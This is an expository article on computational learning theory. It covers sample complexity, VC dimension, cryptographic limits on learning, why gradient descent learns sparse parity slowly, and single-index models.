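# What computation and data budgets imply about what neural networks can learn

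## Three budgets: examples, computation and architecture

Computational learning theory studies how much data and computation a machine needs to learn a rule from examples. The field took shape in the 1980s, and many of its theorems hold for any learner, from a one-line classifier to a large language model. Three things limit a learner: the number of examples it sees, its compute budget (the total number of arithmetic operations available for training or running it), and its architecture (the fixed arrangement of computing units that restricts which functions it can represent). A learner can have enough of one resource and still be limited by another, as when it has more than enough data to determine the right answer but no feasible way to find it.

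### The learning task

A spam filter labels emails from some source, which theorists model as a probability distribution D over possible inputs. Each email x has a correct label f(x), 1 for spam and 0 for anything else, and f is called the target function. The learner receives m examples, each a pair (x, f(x)) with x drawn independently from D, and produces a hypothesis h, which is a rule for labelling emails. A loss measures how wrong a single prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, but a network that outputs probabilities usually trains on the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label.

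Training error is the average loss on the examples the learner has seen. Test error is the average loss on fresh draws from D, which for the simple loss is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x). A lookup table of past emails has zero training error but may be useless on tomorrow's. Using test error to predict performance on tomorrow's emails assumes that they also come from D. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and may find the knowledge worthless in a rain forest.

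### Networks, gradient descent and transformers

A neural network is a circuit of simple units. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, define it as a graph whose connections carry numerical weights and never loop back. Each unit takes the values v₁, v₂, … of the units that feed into it and computes

σ(θ + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …),

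where the w's are the weights, θ is a constant called the bias, and σ is a fixed activation function. A threshold unit outputs 1 if the sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs the sum itself when it is positive and 0 when it is not. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, the number of units is its size, and the number of layers between input and output is its depth. Layers that are neither input nor output are hidden layers.

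Gradient descent sets the parameters. Training starts from random values, takes a small batch of examples, and computes the average loss on that batch and its gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change as each parameter changes. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with a new batch. The update is w ← w − η∇L, where η is the step size. A batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data, but takes far less computation. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the modern version as simple update rules run "for millions of steps, over billions of parameters and trillions of tokens".

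Those tokens are words or fragments of words, the units that a language model takes as input and produces as output. Most language models are transformers, a kind of network built for sequences. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from other positions into each position. The network compares a "query" computed at one position with a "key" computed at each position available to it. It converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, then uses them to average further numbers, the "values", from those positions. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token.

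A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output, and it produces one token. The model appends that token to the text and runs again. Because the number of layers is fixed, one pass has the same number of successive steps for a hard question as for an easy one of the same length.

### How many examples are enough

The standard definition of successful learning goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Valiant's learner saw only positive examples, could sometimes query an oracle, and had to avoid false positives entirely. Servedio sets out the simpler version used today. An algorithm is a probably approximately correct (PAC) learner for a class of possible target functions if, for every target in the class, every distribution D and all small numbers ε and δ, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis whose test error is at most ε. The definition allows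 an error of ε because the sample may miss rare inputs, and a failure probability of δ because the sample may be very unrepresentative. The number of examples the algorithm needs is its sample complexity. Valiant made the theory computational by also requiring the running time to be polynomial, that is, bounded by a fixed power of quantities such as the number of input variables.

For a finite class H of candidate functions the sample complexity follows from a short argument, and Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), give the proof in a few lines. Suppose some candidate fits the data perfectly, and let the learner output any candidate that agrees with all m examples. Call a candidate bad if its test error exceeds ε. A bad candidate agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with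 probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|·e^(−εm). This falls to δ or below once

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

Suppose an email has 100 yes-or-no attributes and the target is a conjunction, a rule such as "attribute 3 and attribute 60 but not attribute 17". Each attribute can be plain, negated or absent in the rule, so there are 3¹⁰⁰ candidates, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the bound is (109.9 + 4.6)/0.01, or roughly 11,450 examples, although there are about 10³⁰ possible emails. The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, which is in effect the length of the description needed to single out one member.

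With a perfect fit, the learner can reject a candidate after a single mistake. If the labels are noisy, or no candidate is exactly right, it has to estimate error rates instead. For that case, Zhao (2026) derives a bound in *From Approximation to Emergence* with 2ε² in the denominator in place of ε, and the same example then needs about 576,000 emails.

Counting candidates fails when the class is infinite, as it is for networks with real-valued weights. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is used instead. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points 0 or 1, some member of the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Intervals on a line can shatter two points but never three, because no interval contains the outer two and misses the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. Half-spaces in n dimensions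 have VC dimension n + 1. The number of parameters does not reliably indicate the VC dimension. For example, the rules "1 if sin(ax) is positive" have one parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension, because a sine wave of suitably high frequency can match any labelling of well-chosen points.

Blumer and colleagues proved that, with unlimited running time, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, and that the number of examples needed then grows in proportion to d, up to a logarithmic factor. For networks of threshold units with p parameters, Zhao derives a VC dimension of O(p log p). A quantity is O(g) if, for large enough inputs, it is at most some constant times g, Ω(g) if it is at least some constant times g, and Θ(g) if it is both. A tilde over the letter means that logarithmic factors are also ignored.

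This theory is of little use for modern networks. Many have far more parameters than training examples, which pushes the bound on test error above 100%. Zhao describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained deep networks on real inputs with randomly assigned labels. With ordinary training, the networks fitted the labels almost perfectly, but their test accuracy stayed at chance. So an architecture that generalises well on true labels can also memorise random ones, and a bound computed from the architecture alone cannot distinguish the two cases. An explanation of why networks generalise has to include the data and which of the many solutions that fit it gradient descent reaches.

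### Why enough examples need not mean enough time

One might suspect that networks fail at a task because they cannot represent the answer. If the network may grow with the problem, this is seldom the trouble. A standard result, which Magen and colleagues use, is that threshold circuits of polynomial size can simulate any computation that runs in polynomial time. Whatever a conventional program can compute quickly, some network of manageable size computes too. (A fixed number of layers is a real restriction, and transformers have one.)

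A polynomial number of examples is enough to learn the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Each such circuit has a description of polynomial length, so ln |H| is polynomial, and so is the number of examples the finite-class bound requires. Servedio draws this conclusion but notes that the argument assumes someone can find a circuit that fits the examples. Trying the circuits one by one takes exponential time. For conjunctions, a faster method starts with a rule that demands every attribute and its negation, and for each positive example removes the demands that the example violates. With 11,450 emails and 200 demands, this takes at most 2.3 million checks, whereas there are 5 × 10⁴⁷ candidate rules. Nobody has such a shortcut for general circuits, and cryptography gives a reason to think that none exists.

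Valiant noted in 1984 that if a cipher is secure even against someone who has seen many messages alongside their encryptions, then its encryption function is easy to compute but impossible to learn efficiently. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) proved theorems based on this idea for much simpler functions. In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes a procedure for encrypting messages and keeps secret the information that makes decryption easy. Eve, an eavesdropper, can generate unlimited training data by encrypting messages of her own, since each ciphertext paired with its message is a labelled example of the decryption function. A small circuit for decryption exists, because Alice uses one. If an efficient algorithm could learn that circuit from examples, Eve could use it to decrypt messages sent to Alice.

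Kearns and Valiant then looked for the simplest functions to which the argument applies. Decryption in the RSA cryptosystem means raising a number to a large secret power, which seems to need a deep circuit. But anyone can compute the successive squares of the ciphertext, so they included those squares in the input. Decryption then only requires multiplying together the right subset. This let them show that an efficient learner for Boolean formulae, finite automata or constant-depth threshold circuits (which they describe as simplified neural networks) would break RSA. The result holds whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes, and even if the learner does only slightly better than guessing.

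A quantum computer could in principle break RSA, so newer results start from problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which seem to resist quantum algorithms as well. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) proves that if such problems are hard, no polynomial-time algorithm, classical or quantum, can learn all ReLU networks with two hidden layers and polynomial size. This holds even though the labels contain no noise and the inputs are uniformly random on a grid, which is about as benign as data can be. Exhaustive search would identify the secret behind the labels from O(N) examples, where N is the secret's length. Theorists call the difference between the number of examples that suffices in principle and the number that known fast algorithms need a computational-statistical gap. Here no polynomial number of examples is enough for a fast learner, so the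 gap is as wide as it can be.

How much this matters for images or text is harder to judge. Each of the hard networks has a cryptographic key hidden in it, and there is no evidence that ordinary photographs contain anything similar. The theorems rule out a proof that some fast method learns every network of a given size. A guarantee for real tasks therefore has to rely on some property of those tasks that the cryptographic examples lack.

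### Three strengths of lower bound

A lower bound is a proof that no method of a stated kind can succeed with fewer resources than a given amount. Such proofs are useful in safety work. For example, one aim of AISI's companion agenda, *Computational Complexity Theory*, is to find out when a weaker system provably cannot supervise a stronger one. How far to trust a lower bound depends on what its proof assumes, and there are three cases.

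Blumer and colleagues give an unconditional lower bound on sample complexity, meaning one that covers every learner and assumes nothing unproved. Suppose the class shatters d points and D is uniform over them. For any point missing from the sample, half of the targets that fit the data label it 0 and half label it 1, so any guess is right for exactly half of them. After m examples, the error averaged over targets is therefore at least (d − m)/(2d). With d = 1,000 and ε and δ at 0.01, every learner needs at least about 960 examples, however much computation it has.

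Other bounds are unconditional but cover only a restricted class of algorithms. For neural networks, the most important such class is statistical query algorithms, which see approximate averages over the data but never single examples. Their standard test case is sparse parity, the next topic. A bound of this type is strong evidence about methods that resemble the restricted class, but it does not rule out a better algorithm outside it, as Qian points out about earlier statistical-query results for the same two-hidden-layer networks.

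Conditional results cover all efficient algorithms but depend on an unproved assumption, such as the security of RSA. Servedio explains why learning theory still needs them. If P equalled NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check would also be easy to solve. Finding a circuit that fits the data would then be easy, and polynomial-size circuits would be efficiently learnable. A proof that they are hard to learn would therefore also prove that P differs from NP, which nobody has done. The assumption behind a conditional result can turn out to be false, as the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which much of the theory of attention's running time depended, did in October 2026.

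Bounds also differ in whether they concern the worst case or the average case. PAC learning requires success on every distribution, and some tasks are hard only because of that requirement. Rules in disjunctive normal form, each an "or" of several conjunctions, illustrate this. On uniformly random inputs, a conjunction of t attributes holds with probability 2^(−t), so a learner can ignore the long ones, and for n attributes and a fixed error rate an algorithm runs in time n^(O(log n)). Other distributions can concentrate on inputs where the long conjunctions matter, and the best algorithm Servedio reports for arbitrary distributions takes time 2^(Õ(n^(1/3))), which is far longer for large n. So even if no algorithm learns quickly on every distribution, one may learn quickly on the distribution at hand. Qian's theorem is stronger in this respect because it assumes a uniform distribution and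 a random secret, and shows that success there would solve even the worst cases of the lattice problems.

Positive results also need care, because test error is an average over D. A filter with 1% error makes about 10,000 mistakes on a million emails, and the PAC guarantee gives no information about which ones. AISI's learning-theory agenda applies this point to safety arguments, noting that average-case behaviour offers little assurance if an attacker can steer a model into rare, unsafe states.

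Finally, O and Ω describe how quantities grow, which can mislead at any particular size. A running time of 2^(n/100) is exponential and one of n² is polynomial, yet at n = 1,000 the first is about a thousand steps and the second is a million. Constants matter for sample sizes too. For the class with d = 1,000, at least 960 examples are necessary, but the general upper bound that Blumer and colleagues prove guarantees success only from about 8.3 million. Both figures grow in proportion to d, so the notation hides the factor of more than 8,000 between them.

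## Sparse parity: a pattern that gradient descent finds slowly

Sparse parity is the task of predicting whether a small, hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) describe a light bulb controlled by k out of n switches, where flipping any one of the k toggles the bulb. The learner sees random settings of all n switches, each with the resulting state of the bulb, and has to work out which k switches control it. A small amount of data determines the answer and a small network can represent it, but gradient descent may need a very large number of steps to find it.

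### Few examples, many candidates

It is convenient to write a one as −1 and a zero as +1. The label is then a product,

χ_S(x) = ∏_{i∈S} x_i,

where S is the secret set of k positions. The product is −1 exactly when S contains an odd number of ones. The inputs are uniformly random.

The number of sets of k positions out of n, written C(n, k), is about 1.7 × 10¹³ when n = 100 and k = 10. Singling out one of these sets takes about 44 bits of information, and each label supplies at most one bit, so a learner needs about 44 examples. Only a few more are enough, because a wrong set predicts a random example's label correctly with probability exactly 1/2. After 54 examples, the expected number of wrong sets that still fit all the data is about 0.001. Testing the sets one at a time would find the right one, but it would take trillions of tests.

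If the labels contain no noise, Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, finds S much faster. Each example gives a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, with one unknown per position. The unknown is 1 if the position belongs to S and 0 if it does not. Solving the system takes about n³ operations, which is a million here, and with 110 random examples the solution is unique more than 99.9% of the time. But a wrong label gives a wrong equation. Theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that with even a small fraction of wrong labels every algorithm needs n^(Ω(k)) steps. Barak, Edelman and colleagues note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that several cryptographic schemes depend on this assumption.

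### What an average can reveal

Gaussian elimination uses the exact contents of individual examples, while gradient descent, at least with large batches, uses averages. In 1998 Michael Kearns introduced a model of learning from averages alone. In this model, a statistical query algorithm chooses a tolerance τ and a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, and receives some number within τ of the average of q over all labelled inputs. Estimating an average that accurately from data takes about 1/τ² examples, or roughly 10,000 for a tolerance of 0.01. Kearns proved that such algorithms need exponentially many queries to learn parities of arbitrary size.

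The parities of two different sets S and S′ are uncorrelated. In their product, any position in both sets contributes x_i² = 1, leaving the parity of the positions that lie in only one set. That parity is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so it averages to zero. A guess with nine of the ten positions right therefore agrees with the labels exactly half the time, as does a guess with none right, so a learner can't tell from accuracy whether it is getting close.

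Because y is always 1 or −1, any query q has the form a(x) + y·b(x), with b also between −1 and 1. The average of a(x) does not depend on S. The average of y·b(x) is the correlation between b and χ_S, called the Fourier coefficient of b at S. Different parities are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular directions, and by a version of Pythagoras's theorem the squares of b's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. So b can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² parities. For every other S, the average of a(x) is a permitted answer, and the learner finds out only that S is not one of those sets.

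One query thus eliminates at most about 1/τ² candidates, and to find S the algorithm needs a number of queries T of roughly

T ≥ τ² · C(n, k).

For n = 100 and k = 10, a statistical query algorithm with a tolerance of 0.01 needs at least 1.7 billion queries. With a tolerance of 0.001 it needs at least 17 million, but each query then corresponds to a million examples. Either way, the number of queries times the examples per query is at least 1.7 × 10¹³, about the number of subsets that exhaustive search would check. This bound is unconditional, but it does not apply to Gaussian elimination, which is not a statistical query algorithm.

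### From queries to gradients

Each entry of the gradient is an average, over the data, of some function of x and y. One step of gradient descent on a network with r parameters therefore amounts to r statistical queries. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, asked how much the gradient at a given setting of the parameters changes when the target changes. For a class H of mutually uncorrelated targets, they proved that the variance of the gradient across targets is at most

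G² / |H|,

where G measures the size of the derivatives of the network's output. The target enters the gradient only through its correlations with those derivatives. The squares of the correlations have a fixed total, which the |H| candidates have to share. For 10-sparse parities on 100 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical size of at most G divided by four million. Sampling noise in a batch of m examples is around G/√m, so the signal stands out only when m is in the region of 10¹³. The theorem holds for every architecture.

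In their experiment, the hidden set was a random subset of the d input bits, containing about half of them. The network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, which is more than enough to represent any parity of those bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew. At around d = 30, the network did no better than chance after any reasonable amount of training time.

Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, extended the argument to targets that are only nearly uncorrelated. They defined the cross-predictability of a class as

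E_{F,F′} [ (E_X F(X)F′(X))² ],

that is, draw two targets at random, measure their correlation over the inputs, square it, and average over the draws. For k-sparse parities the correlation is 1 if the two draws coincide and 0 otherwise, so the cross-predictability is 1/C(n, k). If this quantity shrinks faster than every polynomial in n, then gradient descent with a little random noise in each step cannot do appreciably better than guessing in polynomial time, on any network of polynomial size. The noise can be exponentially small. Sparse parity meets the condition as soon as k grows with n, however slowly. For constant k it does not, and gradient descent can then succeed on a network whose first layer computes all C(n, k) parities in advance.

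Abbe and Sandon also trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 pictures of a 13-by-13 grid, with each square black or white at random. Each picture was labeled by whether its number of black squares was odd or even. The network learned the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones.

### A long plateau and then a jump

None of this rules out learning with about n^k computation when k is small. To see whether ordinary training comes close to that amount, Barak and colleagues tried 15 configurations, including two-layer ReLU networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units and single neurons with a sine-wave activation. They ran every combination of n = 10, 20 or 30 with k = 2, 3 or 4, varied the loss, the initialisation and the batch size (from 1 to 1,024), and drew fresh examples at every step. In every case, with at least one of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25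 runs reached perfect accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps. Small transformers also learned, though less reliably, and only with batches of 16 or more. The number of steps grew roughly as n^(αk) for a small constant α.

In most configurations the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped quickly to zero. The timing of this drop does not fit a random search for S. Such a search is most likely to succeed on its first attempt, but among a million repeated runs Barak and colleagues found none that finished much sooner than usual. How long a run took also depended mostly on the initial weights, and much less on which examples it drew.

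Their explanation starts with a single ReLU neuron whose weights all equal one. The gradient for weight i is, up to sign, the correlation between χ_S(x)·x_i and a majority vote of the inputs. If i belongs to S, multiplying by x_i cancels that position and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. If not, the result is a parity of k + 1 bits. Majority correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, so the gradient is slightly larger at the relevant positions. The difference is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples. There are n weights, and so n queries, which brings the total to n^k and matches the lower bound. Training accumulates this small difference. The researchers found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily throughout the plateau, while loss and accuracy barely moved.

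The jump comes from the way the relevant weights reinforce one another. Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified network that divides the inputs into k blocks of n′ = n/k, with one relevant position in each, and multiplies together one linear function per block. If all weights start at 1 and the steps are infinitesimally small, the weight v on each relevant position obeys

dv/dt = v^(k−1),

because the gradient in one block is the product of the relevant weights in the other k − 1. For k ≥ 3 the solution grows faster and faster and becomes infinite at time 1/(k − 2). The output, however, stays close to random until v is comparable to √n′, the combined size of the irrelevant weights in a block. By then only a fraction n′^(1−k/2) of the time remains. With k = 4 and blocks of 100 inputs, the error is still about 39% when 99% of the time has gone.

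The experiments are small, with only 27,405 candidate sets at n = 30 and k = 4. The exponent got worse at larger n, so the near-match with n^k does not continue indefinitely under standard training. The theory also does not fully account for the experiments. The convergence proof for ReLU networks needs batches of order n^k, large enough to reveal S in a single step, but a batch of one was enough in practice. A second proof covers every batch size, but only for the simplified network, and it allows about n′^(2k−1) steps.

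### Paying in data, width, time or luck

Fresh examples at every step tie the amount of data to the amount of training. Edelman and colleagues separated the two by reusing a fixed dataset of m examples. They restated the lower bound as a trade-off: leaving out logarithmic factors, a network with r parameters that trains for T steps can succeed with probability δ on every parity only if

m · r · T ≥ δ · C(n, k) / 2.

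This barrier is weaker than it may look. For n = 100 and k = 10, a network with a million parameters and 10,000 examples clears it after about 900 steps, although it may still fail to learn the parity. But for n = 1,000 and k = 30, there are about 2.4 × 10⁵⁷ candidates, and no feasible combination of parameters, examples and steps comes close to clearing the barrier.

Width can replace data because a wide network runs many searches in parallel. Suppose each hidden unit starts with only s nonzero incoming weights. The chance that these include all k relevant positions is about (s/n)^k. A unit that has all k only needs to learn parity on s bits instead of n, which takes far fewer examples. Edelman and colleagues proved that a network with width of order (n/s)^k can learn the parity from about n²(s/k)^(k−1) log n examples. If s is a fixed fraction of n, the network can be narrow but needs about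 n^(k+1) examples. Reducing s to a constant lowers the number of examples to about n² log n but requires the width to grow as n^k.

The researchers tested the trade-off with about 200,000 training runs. The two-layer networks had between 10 and 100,000 hidden units, and the datasets had between 100 and a million examples. The tasks used n from 50 to 300 and k = 3 or 4. A run succeeded if it reached a test error of 10% or less within 100,000 steps, and each setting had 50 runs. Extra width never lowered the success rate by more than chance would explain, and at some dataset sizes it raised the rate from 0% to 100%. A bound based on VC dimension would predict the opposite, since a larger network has more capacity to overfit. In some settings, the success rate fell as the dataset grew, then recovered as it grew further, which the researchers do not explain.

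Near the smallest workable dataset size, networks fitted the training examples long before they did well on new ones, a delay known as grokking. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) proposes changing the update rule to shorten this delay. It uses sparse parity as a test, with up to 400 bits for k = 2 and fewer bits for k = 3 and 4.

Edelman and colleagues then tried wide networks with sparse starting weights on 16 real tabular datasets from areas such as credit and particle physics. Such data often has a few relevant columns among many irrelevant ones, and methods based on decision trees tend to beat networks on it. With the full datasets, the best network had a lower error than the best random forest on seven of the 16 tasks. Width and sparse starting weights tended to improve the networks, but with 1% of the training data the forests were still ahead on 14 tasks, sometimes by very little.

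### How small batches escape the bound

The statistical query bound relies on every average being off by up to τ, in whichever direction helps the learner least. The bound can fail altogether if gradients are precise and batches are small. With a batch of one, the gradient is a function of a single example, and a suitably designed network can recover that example from it. With a batch of b, the average of any yes-or-no quantity is a multiple of 1/b, so if the error is below 1/(2b), rounding recovers the exact count.

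*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), by Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, proves this. With tolerance below 1/(2b), queries on batches can imitate any algorithm that learns from m examples, adding at most δ to its error and using 10m(n + 1)/δ queries. Imitating Gaussian elimination on 110 examples of 100 bits, with δ = 0.1, takes about 1.1 million queries. The number is large for such a small problem, but it grows only polynomially. Abbe and Sandon had already shown, in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), that stochastic gradient descent on an actual neural network can do the same. Their network's special architecture and carefully chosen starting weights make training carry out the steps of a general-purpose computer, including those of Gaussian elimination.

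The lower bound applies only to gradient descent whose gradients are noisy, or averaged over so many examples that individual examples have no discernible effect. Without those conditions, gradient descent can learn parities on a specially built network. This has little bearing on ordinary training, because whoever builds the network has to put the learning algorithm into it beforehand. But hardness for ordinary networks still needs its own proof, one that uses something about their architecture or initialisation. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), standard fully connected networks are expected to need on the order of n^(k−1) steps for k ≥ 2, but this is still a conjecture in general and has been proved only under specific assumptions, such as noise added to the exact average gradient.

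### Proofs for ordinary networks

The original argument also leaves a second gap, because it shows that every algorithm fails on some parity but not why networks in practice fail even on one known in advance, the parity of all the bits. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved a result for each parity separately. Such a result can't cover every learner, because a program could simply output the known parity. Their theorem covers a ReLU network with one hidden layer and Gaussian starting weights, trained on the exact average gradient plus Gaussian noise. The loss is minus the correlation between output and label, so it is −1 for a perfect copy of the parity and 0 for an output uncorrelated with it. Unless the number of steps or the width is exponential in |S|, the loss almost certainly ends within e^(−|S|/18) of zero.

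The proof uses the same Fourier coefficients as the analysis of the plateau. For a neuron with equal weights, the correlation between its on-off pattern and a parity can be as large as about |S|^(−1/2). Shoshani and Shamir showed that for random Gaussian weights, the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−|S|/4). The gradient is then so weak that the added noise overwhelms it, and the weights drift at random.

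The theorem is consistent with the successful runs at k = 3 or 4 because it applies only to parities of more than about log n bits. Its constants are so large that, with 3,000 input bits, 3,000 hidden units, noise of variance 1 and a million steps, it applies only to parities of at least 2,264 bits, whereas experiments already fail at around 30 input bits. The theorem therefore explains why the difficulty grows exponentially but does not predict when training starts to fail.

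The added noise is still artificial. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, removed it for a slightly different target, the function sin(u·x), where x is Gaussian and u is an unknown vector of length √n. For a suitable u, this function equals a parity on inputs of ±1. They considered plain stochastic gradient descent, one example at a time, on a two-layer network with random starting weights and a small step size. For sufficiently large n, the loss stays exponentially close to its initial value for at least e^(n^(1/3)) steps. This is the strongest evidence so far that the difficulty comes from ordinary training rather than from a pessimistic model of noise. However, e^(n^(1/3)) is only about 22,000 at n = 1,000, and it becomes prohibitive at much larger n.

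*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) turns the statistical query bound into a requirement on the network at the start of training. For a broad class of learners, the initial "effective width", a measure based on the activity of the hidden units, must exceed a threshold that depends on C(n, k). Below that threshold, different parities produce the same all-zero gradients, so the gradients carry no information about which parity to learn.

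### How much real data resembles parity

Parity is hard because knowing only some of the positions in S doesn't help predict the label, but small changes to the task can make partial knowledge useful. If the target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, a network can learn x₁ first, since x₁ alone correlates with the target, and then add one position at a time. Edelman and colleagues cite evidence from Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz that the time to learn a sparse function depends on the largest number of new positions the network must find at once. Worked steps in the training data help in much the same way, by providing a training signal for each partial parity. Barak and colleagues also point to proofs that networks learn parities in polynomial time when the distribution of inputs reveals information about S.

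Abbe and Sandon doubt that typical image or sound tasks have the low cross-predictability that makes parity hard. For example, whether a photograph shows an outdoor scene correlates with whether its top left pixel is sky blue, and a randomly initialised network probably already computes something slightly correlated with that, which gives training a place to start. This argument is informal and concerns the label as a whole. A task that is easy on average could still contain a parity-like part, and Barak and colleagues leave open how often language or programming tasks do. If a task does contain such a part, a flat loss curve is poor evidence that the network won't soon learn it.

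## One hidden direction: how many examples a fast learner needs

With sparse parity, a nearly right guess predicts no better than a completely wrong one. Many tasks are easier in this respect, and theorists study them with the single-index model, in which the label depends on the input only through one weighted sum and the learner has to find the weights. A slightly better guess at the weights gives a slightly lower loss, so gradient descent has a slope to follow. The number of examples it needs depends heavily on the shape of the function that maps the weighted sum to the label.

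### The single-index model

Each input x is a list of d numbers drawn independently from the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. A hidden vector w* of length 1 defines the number z = w*·x, and the label is y = g(z), sometimes with noise added, where g is called the link function. Whatever w* is, z also follows the standard normal distribution, so the labels alone contain no information about the direction of w*.

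The overlap m = w·w* measures how good a guess w is. It is 1 for a perfect guess and 0 for a perpendicular one. A random guess has an overlap of magnitude about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues prove in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) that a brute-force search over directions finds w* to any fixed accuracy from a number of examples proportional to d. But the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d.

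### A nearly flat start

To see what faster methods need, we can split g into Hermite polynomials, the first four of which are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3. Hermite polynomials serve the same purpose here as parities do for bits. Any two of them are uncorrelated when z is standard normal, and every well-behaved g is a constant plus a weighted sum of them. If a guess has overlap m with w*, the k-th polynomial of w·x and the k-th polynomial of w*·x have correlation m^k. An overlap of 0.03 gives a correlation of 0.03 through the first polynomial, but only about 0.00003 through the third.

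Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, introduced the information exponent, which in this setting is the degree k of the first Hermite polynomial that appears in g. Both z and z³ have exponent 1, because z³ equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z. The function z³ − 3z has exponent 3, because subtracting 3z removes the part of z³ that correlates with z. A learner that fits this function with squared error has an average loss of 12(1 − m³), plus any noise. At d = 1,000, a random start lowers the loss by about three parts in 100,000 compared with m = 0.

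One-pass gradient descent uses each example once. With step size δ/d, a step raises the overlap on average by about (δ/d)·m^(k−1), ignoring constants. For k of 3 or more, climbing from 1/√d to a sizeable overlap then takes about d^(k/2)/δ steps. A larger δ would shorten the climb, but each example also moves the overlap randomly by about δ/d, and over T steps these movements add up to about δ√T/d. They must not swamp the starting overlap of 1/√d, so δ can be at most about √(d/T). Putting that into the first estimate gives

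T ≈ d^(k−1).

For z³ − 3z and d = 1,000, that is a million examples to find a thousand numbers. Ben Arous and colleagues proved this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for k ≥ 3 when the starting overlap is positive and the weights are rescaled to length 1 after every step. Nearly all the examples are used to reach a noticeable overlap, and the rest of the learning needs only a number proportional to d. In their simulations with d = 3,000, randomly started runs received 90 million examples, ten times d², and used most of them to reach a noticeable overlap. Runs that started at an overlap of 0.5 received 1.5 million examples and converged quickly.

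The rescaling doesn't matter much for the lower bound. Barzilai and Shamir showed that plain gradient descent, one example at a time, needs at least about d^(k−1) examples on a broad set of networks. Their proof uses no statistical queries and instead compares training with a random walk. Each update adds a multiple of the current input to the first-layer weights. If the multiples were constants, after T steps the weights would have a length of about √(Td) but a component of only about √T along w*, so the overlap would stay near 1/√d. The multiples depend on the data, but the comparison still roughly holds as long as rare, very large gradients do not dominate.

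### Learners limited to correlations

For a network with output f, the gradient of the squared loss (f − y)² is proportional to f∇f − y∇f. The label appears only as a multiplier of something computed from the input. At any fixed setting of the weights, then, the average gradient depends on the target only through correlations with y. Theorists call a learner restricted to such averages a correlational statistical query algorithm. (The statistical query algorithms of the parity section may average any bounded function of x and y.)

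Two hidden directions picked at random have an overlap of about 1/√d, so their labels have a correlation of about d^(−k/2). For a typical direction, a query then gives a signal of at most about d^(−k/4), the square root of that correlation. An average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n, which suggests that the learner needs n ≈ d^(k/2) examples unless it makes exponentially many queries. For z³ − 3z this is d^1.5, or about 31,600 examples at d = 1,000. The last step, from accuracy to examples, is a rule of thumb and not a theorem about gradient descent, but gradient descent on a smoothed version of the loss does reach this rate.

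### Transforming the label first

A learner can do much better if it is allowed to transform the label before correlating it. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of y·z is zero, but the average of y³·z is 324, so cubing the labels lowers the task's information exponent from 3 to 1.

Thresholding also works and is easier to picture. The function z³ − 3z exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2. So the learner can keep the inputs with labels above 2, flip the signs of the inputs with labels below −2, and discard the rest, which leaves about 4.6% of the examples. The average of these inputs points roughly along w*. At d = 1,000, the learner needs about 17,000 examples in total, or 17 per dimension, to reach an overlap of 0.9. This ratio stays the same as d grows.

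Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent k* as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. It is 1 for z³ − 3z, and at most 2 for every polynomial. They prove that statistical query algorithms with polynomially many queries need about d^(k*/2) examples when k* is 2 or more, under the same rule of thumb, and they give a fast algorithm that matches this bound. For z²e^(−z²), k* and the information exponent are both 4, so transforming the labels doesn't lower the exponent. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

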